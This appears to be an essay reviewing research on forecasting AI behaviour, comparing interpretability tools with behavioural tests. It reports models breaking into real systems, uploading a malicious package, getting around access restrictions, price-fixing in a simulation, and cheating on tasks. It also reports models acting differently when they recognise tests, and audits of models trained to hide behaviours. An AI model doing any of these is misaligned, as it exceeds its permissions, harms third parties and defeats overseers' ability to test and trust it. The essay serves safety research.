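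One explanation treats the assistant as a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, while learning to predict text written by and about people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. To forecast the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request that way, and predict that the assistant will become more like that character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a colleague's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on insecure code should make the assistant more malicious elsewhere.

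The rule also covers odder cases. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might have. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of those answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

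The most persuasive evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the requests so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The model doesn't become broadly misaligned. A forecaster who looked only at the training answers would expect the same outcome in both cases. The persona account predicts the difference, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

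This account is attractive for forecasting because it replaces billions of weights with a few traits that people already know how to reason about. But it predicts the direction of a change, not its size, and the training data may fit several characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of training a model on wrong answers to medical questions, which could come from a malicious character or a sarcastic one. The two would look alike in the training data but behave differently afterwards. Two networks that agree on every input anyone has tried present the same practical identifiability problem. This ambiguity would also help explain why Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. They could partly predict the unevenness from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

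Some behaviour fits no plausible character. Models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and strings of apparent gibberish can make them comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model, just as a character may say something false because the author doesn't know better. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, and someone who forecasts from the character alone will still fail to predict such behaviour. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

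It is also risky to infer the character from what a model says about itself. Marks and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it will object to retraining that would make it answer them. But a forecaster who relied on Claude Fable 5's stated view of price-fixing would have been wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation, after earlier describing the practice as unethical. We can't infer from a single case how often models act against their stated values. The case is also compatible with the persona account, since people also do things they have condemned.

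### The same model in a different situation

The price-fixing example appears in an assessment of four much more serious incidents. Anthropic had given Claude models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

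Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None had combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests had found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. These rates come from different mixtures of models, and the search missed the fourth incident. Still, the gap is so large that a rate of harmful action means little unless the forecaster also describes the situation.

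The models also responded to different cues when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself during the original incident, after identifying its target as real. But it continued the attack in most re-runs, so its good conduct in the original run may have been luck.

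More cases followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. The cases show forecasters that a model with internet access will meet obstacles that no tester has planned.

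Conduct can also change when a model works alongside copies of itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the result shows which one the agents favoured.

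With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a test of the single agent nor a test of the team on another task would have predicted these results.

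Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it. Allowing for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. On the news task, this explanation held consistently for only one model. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a shared safety specification. All the teams used Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently.

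### When a model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations.

A model's ability to recognise tests doesn't distort the forecast if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But suppose it misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.15%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 4.8%, roughly thirty times higher. Running more test queries would make the developer's estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.15%.

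Signs of such awareness are growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the model in November 2026, reports more of them than before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits of its models. The audits look for internal signs that a model treats a situation as a test and that this affects a choice it makes. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use them to correct a test result.

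Researchers can measure the effect by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, likewise reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they strengthened it.

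But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the description was correct and worsened it if not. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly. A developer therefore can't assume that real conduct will be worse than the test result, or apply one correction to every model.

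More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. In replayed ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Agents are harder to test realistically because a replay has to imitate the files, websites and other tools that their conduct depends on. When a second model simulated the tools' responses without extra help, a judge comparing a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original transcript, the matching code, a record of past tool responses and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original transcript helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one.

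## Direct comparisons: predicting from a model's internals and from its behaviour

Even a realistic test can't distinguish two models if they give the same output for every input in the test but follow different rules on later inputs. The difference might be visible in their internals. Researchers have begun to check this by comparing forecasts based on a model's internal activity with forecasts based on its outputs, its transcripts or its training settings.

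### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all the training labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. For example, "(())" is true under both rules and "((()" is false under both. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "())(", which is true under the counting rule but false under the nesting rule.

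All 270 models got at least 99% of the familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 models always answered "true", as the counting rule requires, while 28 came close to the nesting rule by answering "false" at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered based on the first symbol alone. That shortcut gets half of the false familiar strings wrong, so the models can't have relied on it there. In the most extreme case, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data shifted the score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

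### Attention patterns as predictors

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from there. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of each familiar string, where the model produces its label. A position breaks the nesting rule if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as they do at the third symbol of "())(". Some heads gave all the rule-breaking positions more weight than any of the others, or gave them all less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated rule-breaking positions from the rest in this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

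Predicting from a hierarchical head that a model would follow the nesting rule was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings by that rule. But the method missed 32% of the models that did so, because they had no hierarchical head.

A forecaster could also use the training settings instead of the internals, since the settings strongly affect the rule a model learns. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, for example. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on models they had kept out of the fitting. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

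| Predictor | Other models with the same settings seen | Settings never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings predict best when the forecaster has already seen how similar models turned out. When the settings are unfamiliar, they predict little better than guessing, while internal measurements still work fairly well. The evidence for unfamiliar settings is weaker, because only six combinations of settings had produced both kinds of model.

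The attention statistics are 15 summary numbers, such as the largest weight, that are unrelated to nesting. They predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so a good forecast here didn't require knowing what any head was doing. The statistics capture a coarse regularity inside the network.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. In training sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main verb's auxiliary, so a model can learn either to move the first auxiliary to the front or to move the main verb's auxiliary, which is the grammatical rule. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The models had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecaster couldn't use the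 settings to predict which rule a model would follow. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted use of the grammatical rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the grammatical rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. A forecast based on the head would have done modestly better, at about 72%.

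In both experiments, Li and colleagues also relied on many similar models whose behaviour on new inputs they could check. A developer with only one large model would have to assume that a pattern means the same thing in her model as in the small ones.

### Patterns that predict a behaviour without producing it

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule because they carry it out, by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly, which erases the attention patterns. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string also ends on such a position, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

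After the change, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Both types of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow the rule, even though the sign-matching pattern interfered with following it. That pattern may be a by-product of learning the rule, or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

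However, Li and colleagues had sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster would have seen, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. In the question-forming models, erasing the attention pattern changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

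Testing a component only on familiar inputs can also be misleading, because a component that seems dispensable on those inputs may matter a great deal on others. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings.

### Checking whether a model still takes the same steps

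In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the most reliable predictors are features that help cause the behaviour. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong after the wording or format of the questions changed.

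In one of their five tasks, the model must determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A simple algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the results. Earlier work had shown that models can use such an algorithm. Huang and colleagues located the intermediate results in the model's activity with swaps like those in the XOR example.

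The main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activity that should hold an intermediate result from a run on a new question into runs on old questions that the model answered correctly. If the old answers change in the way the algorithm requires, the model has probably computed that result properly, and its answer to the new question is more likely to be right. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a classifier to read the intermediate result and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error.

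Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. The table shows each method's AUROC on familiar questions and after one change to the questions. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best score.

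| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Naming the recipient of a gift, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
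| Following an instruction, prompt rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar price questions, but it lost most of its predictive value when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. Choosing a method by its score on familiar questions would therefore have been a mistake. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such changes, two for each task. Value probing was less dependable, scoring 0.61 with names from another language, well below the score for the model's own confidence.

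Counterfactual simulation works best where researchers already know the algorithm. MMLU questions range from international law to abstract algebra and have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The method did slightly worse than confidence on familiar MMLU questions, and only slightly better after Huang and colleagues added distracting text.

Counterfactual simulation also makes a different kind of forecast from the one Li and colleagues made. They used only familiar strings to predict what a model would do with new ones. Counterfactual simulation needs the new question itself and is used to judge an answer the model has already given. It could flag likely errors while a model is in use, but a developer couldn't use it before release to predict how the model will handle questions nobody has written yet.

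### When a cause is a good predictor

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Li and colleagues compare many models to find which rule each one follows. Any trace of the rule can identify it, even one that doesn't cause the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues compare many questions put to one model to find where its computation goes wrong. Here it helps to examine the computation itself, because a feature that merely accompanies right answers may stop doing so when the format changes.

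A feature can have a causal role and still predict poorly. Huang and colleagues found that some activity in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors on new questions poorly. They think the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right.

So a forecaster can't choose features by causal tests alone. If she has no results from the new kind of input, it is still sensible to choose features that play a causal role on familiar inputs, though the experiments with parentheses show that this role can change. A model may contain several valid circuits for the same task, but that is less of a worry as long as the one she found keeps predicting correctly.

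### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

Some internal measurements are much better predictors than others. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE features help detect harmful requests in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They expected a classifier limited to a few features to pick up only the concepts that matter, and so to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

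They trained classifiers on the activity of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, for about 4,000 prompts. Some prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and also included harmless requests that quoted a harmful one, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

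In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results.

These findings count against SAE features as a basis for such predictions, but not against internal measurements in general, because the linear probe that outperformed them at Google DeepMind also uses the model's internal activity. The prediction target was also a property of the request, not the model's behaviour, since Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful whether or not the model complied with it.

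### A probe that did worse than a constant forecast

In another comparison, the behavioural predictor did much better. The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* includes a pilot experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, with two sets of factual questions. On out-of-distribution questions, a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.501, while a predictor based on behavioural features scored 0.104.

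The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, about half the probe's score. We would expect a score near 0.5 from a probe that is almost certain every time but right only half the time.

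The behavioural score is hard to interpret because the Brier score also depends on how common the event is. If a small model answered only 12% of hard questions correctly, a forecaster who said 12% every time would score about 0.106 without distinguishing between questions. Recalibrating the probe to give less extreme probabilities could also have improved its score a good deal. The pilot shows that a probe can fail badly on unfamiliar questions, but it covered only one small model and two sets of questions, which is too little to show that behavioural features generally predict better.

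### Auditors looking for hidden behaviour

Two larger studies from 2026 gave AI agents different tools and compared what they could find out or predict. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

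The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best external tool. That tool used a second AI model to write varied opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also external.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped the agent with some models and hurt it with others. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools raised its average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models that had received the stronger kind.

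One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone. SAE features pointed it towards AI policy and raised the number of successes to eight, while two of the external tools raised it to 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have used the same evidence better, so the internal tools' poor results may be partly due to this agent's limitations.

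### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

AuditBench measures whether an agent can discover a planted behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviours that arose on their own. They collected unexpected responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, edited the prompts, and measured how often each behaviour then occurred.

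In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", only one of 30 responses contained this mistake.

The forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading the internal activity of the model under study. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe the activity or answer questions about it in ordinary English.

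None of the tools measurably improved the forecasts. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and how much the forecaster could use it. All of these changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Karvonen and colleagues got similar results when they studied a second model and when they used forecasters from OpenAI and Google.

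The tools influenced the forecasts, but they misled the forecaster about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the forecaster could already see in the transcript. For edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that wrote free descriptions named that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

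Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. The trained models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone. A different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so any special access the models had to their own internals gave them no measurable advantage.

This is strong evidence that current tools for reading activity add little when a capable forecaster has the transcript. But the comparison favoured the transcript, because Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviours with a fairly simple cause that they could test by editing the prompt. Similar tools have worked better in audits, perhaps because a planted behaviour often leaves traces in a model's activity that don't come from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter the model's activity, because using one would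 come close to running the experiment.

The result matters for the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models, which sometimes use such tools to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing a restriction as legitimate. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive. They also note that most of these case studies don't compare the tool with someone who has read only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool added.

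### Prediction as a test of interpretation

Li and colleagues propose judging interpretations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs, alongside the usual causal tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures before they happen.

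In one thought experiment, a translation model is trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and sentences like those in the training data can't show which. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could distinguish them, because the two interpretations predict different responses to it.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and conclude that none meets all three standards. They give attention-based methods no credit for prediction, which is hard to reconcile with what Li and colleagues found.

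Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say in advance what they expect a model to do. They contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted the existence of a moth with an equally long tongue. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues add that successful prediction is necessary for understanding but doesn't prove it.

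The position paper with the Gemma pilot proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, open to any method, with four levels of difficulty. Its hardest test would be whether a method developed on one model still works on another. The benchmark would use scores like the Brier score, on which forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs.

In a fair test, the forecaster fixes both the forecasts and the definitions before seeing the results. The OpenAI team fixed its replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. If the definitions aren't fixed too, someone could adjust the 80% threshold for a hierarchical head after seeing the results to make the heads look more predictive. The strictest test of that definition would apply it unchanged to new models whose behaviour nobody has yet examined.

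The test should also compare the forecast from the internals with the strongest available forecast made without them. If Li and colleagues had compared hierarchical heads only with guessing, they would not have found that the training settings can predict better. For a new version of an existing model, the comparison should include the simple forecast that it will behave like the previous one.

The methods should also have equal resources. Counterfactual simulation runs the model many times for each question, whereas measuring the model's confidence requires only one answer. A forecaster could instead use the extra runs to ask the question in different ways and check whether the answers agree. AuditBench limited its agent to 25,000 tokens but didn't count the output of the agent's tools. The best external tools also called a second model to write prompts, so extra computation may explain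 part of their advantage.

Running the experiment is sometimes the cheapest option. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one to two dollars on each investigation, including a series of prompt edits. But when a company has to check millions of conversations, reading the model's internals can be cheaper. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends using a language model for most classification tasks, though it notes that probes are extremely cheap and fast when they read activity that the model is already computing. A probe might then be the better choice even if a language model reading every transcript would be somewhat more accurate.

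## The dispute over what interpretability should aim for

If today's tools for reading a model's activity don't help a capable forecaster who already has a transcript, what should interpretability research aim for? Researchers give very different answers, partly because they have different forecasts in mind.

### Whether anything can beat running the system

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every moment in between. With other systems, the only way to learn their future seems to be to let them run. Physicists call these systems computationally irreducible. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that advanced AI agents will probably be irreducible for the same reasons ecosystems are. Nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, and the interactions among a great many parts can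 produce situations that have never occurred before.

Park concludes that a developer who knows exactly where an agent will work should run it in a copy of that environment. A developer who doesn't know needs a coarse model built on sound first principles. It will make few predictions, but they may hold in unfamiliar conditions. Park's example is Fisher's principle, which says that most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring. If males become rarer, each male fathers more offspring on average, so parents of sons have more grandchildren and the numbers even out. The argument requires no knowledge of an animal's genes or brain, but it predicts only one trait. Coarse models are usually less precise than this, predicting only whether something will rise or fall. Park would therefore base safety on simple measures, such as limiting what an AI can do.

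In the comments on the post, Erik Jenner replied that fine detail can lead to coarse predictions. Someone who learned from a strong chess program's network that it searches through possible moves and puts a high value on winning positions could forecast that it will win, even though nobody can forecast its moves without running it. Jenner also doubted that running the system is enough. To find out by experiment whether a model is deceptive, a tester has to fool it into thinking it has a real chance to act. This objection has become stronger since 2022 because models have got better at recognising tests.

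Cellular automata, which are much simpler systems, show how coarse prediction and irreducibility can go together. A cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for a coarser version of each. Under rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random, but three black cells in a row can appear only in the middle of five that were black one step earlier. A run of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end with every step, and no new run of three or more ever forms. A run of 101 black cells shrinks to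 41 after 30 steps, whatever the rest of the row does.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version of 240 of the 256 rules, though some of these versions are as complicated as the originals. Rule 146 may not be irreducible, because rule 110 is the only rule of this kind that has been proved irreducible. Their coarse forecast for rule 110 is trivial, namely that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only at the start.

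These results support Park's claim that coarse predictions are possible in irreducible systems. They also support Jenner. Israeli and Goldenfeld needed the fine rule to find the coarse one, so irreducibility isn't a reason to ignore a system's internals. They grouped cells into blocks, treated certain blocks as equivalent, and used the fine rule to check that equivalent blocks always had equivalent futures.

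Park accepted in the discussion that a lucky researcher might extract important coarse facts from a network, but expected this to be slow and inefficient. He cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a warning. Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, thought ordinary mismanagement might explain the project's failure. Beren added that AI researchers can read every weight and repeat an experiment on identical copies of a network, which neuroscientists can't do with brains. Irreducibility can't settle how much time and effort extracting such facts would take, and the direct comparisons of internal and external predictors gave mixed evidence on this.

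### Estimating an average from the weights

Park also claims that when the environment is fully known, no shortcut based on an agent's internals can beat running the agent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, has found such a shortcut for one narrow kind of forecast. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over a bell-shaped distribution of inputs without running the network.

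For example, suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its output over 10,000 random inputs would give the same answer to within about 0.006. Wu and colleagues do a similar calculation for each layer in turn. They track each neuron's average activity, how pairs of neurons vary together and, when they need more accuracy, how far the joint distribution departs from a bell curve.

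The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version of its method is about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The gain was greatest for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as N samples, the method could sometimes estimate a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, even though N samples would usually contain no such event.

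The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why knowing the structure helps in estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe occurs exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it. If she knows the structure, she can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

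However, the networks in these experiments had random weights, as they would before training. Training creates more complicated departures from a bell curve, which the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC studied three and fully understood the smallest but not the largest. Park's claim is therefore false for some networks, but ARC is far from having a shortcut for a trained language model, let alone one acting in a complicated environment.

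### Working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that because AI models are complex systems, researchers should start with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as directions, instead of neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They have used this approach, called representation engineering, to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

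Hendrycks and Hiscott's most interesting argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could do the same work. They say the explanation leaves out the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise.

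Suppose a model follows a simple rule on all but one in a million prompts. A statement of the rule is almost always right, but it is useless for predicting the exceptions. This is true whether the statement describes a circuit, a direction or a refusal rate. A direction reduces thousands of numbers to one, and a benchmark score discards even more information. This objection therefore applies to coarse descriptions at least as much as to circuits.

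Some of their evidence for the top-down approach has the same weakness. They point out that a model's overall behaviour often stays largely the same when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. But overall behaviour mostly reflects responses to ordinary prompts, so this result is weak evidence about responses to rare ones.

A short description can still keep edge cases. The coarse version of rule 146 describes long runs of black cells exactly, although it leaves out almost everything else. The probes on the insecure-code models reduced a model's activity to a single number, yet they predicted almost perfectly when the hidden trigger would fire. As with sloppy models, a simplified description is reliable for questions that depend only on what it keeps. A description designed to fit average behaviour will probably lose the edge cases, but it is possible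 to design one that keeps a particular edge case. The forecaster has to know which cases to look for, so unknown ones remain a problem at every level of description.

ARC avoids the dispute by giving up on short explanations. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, because an algorithm, not a person, will use it to estimate how often something goes wrong. If this ever works for trained models, people would be able to forecast rare behaviour without understanding it.

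The comparison with weather doesn't settle which level is best for ordinary predictions on new inputs. Linear probes beat SAE features at recognising harmful requests, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But when the format of the questions changed, checking the steps of a model's algorithm usually worked better than using a probe.

### The hope for a brain scan

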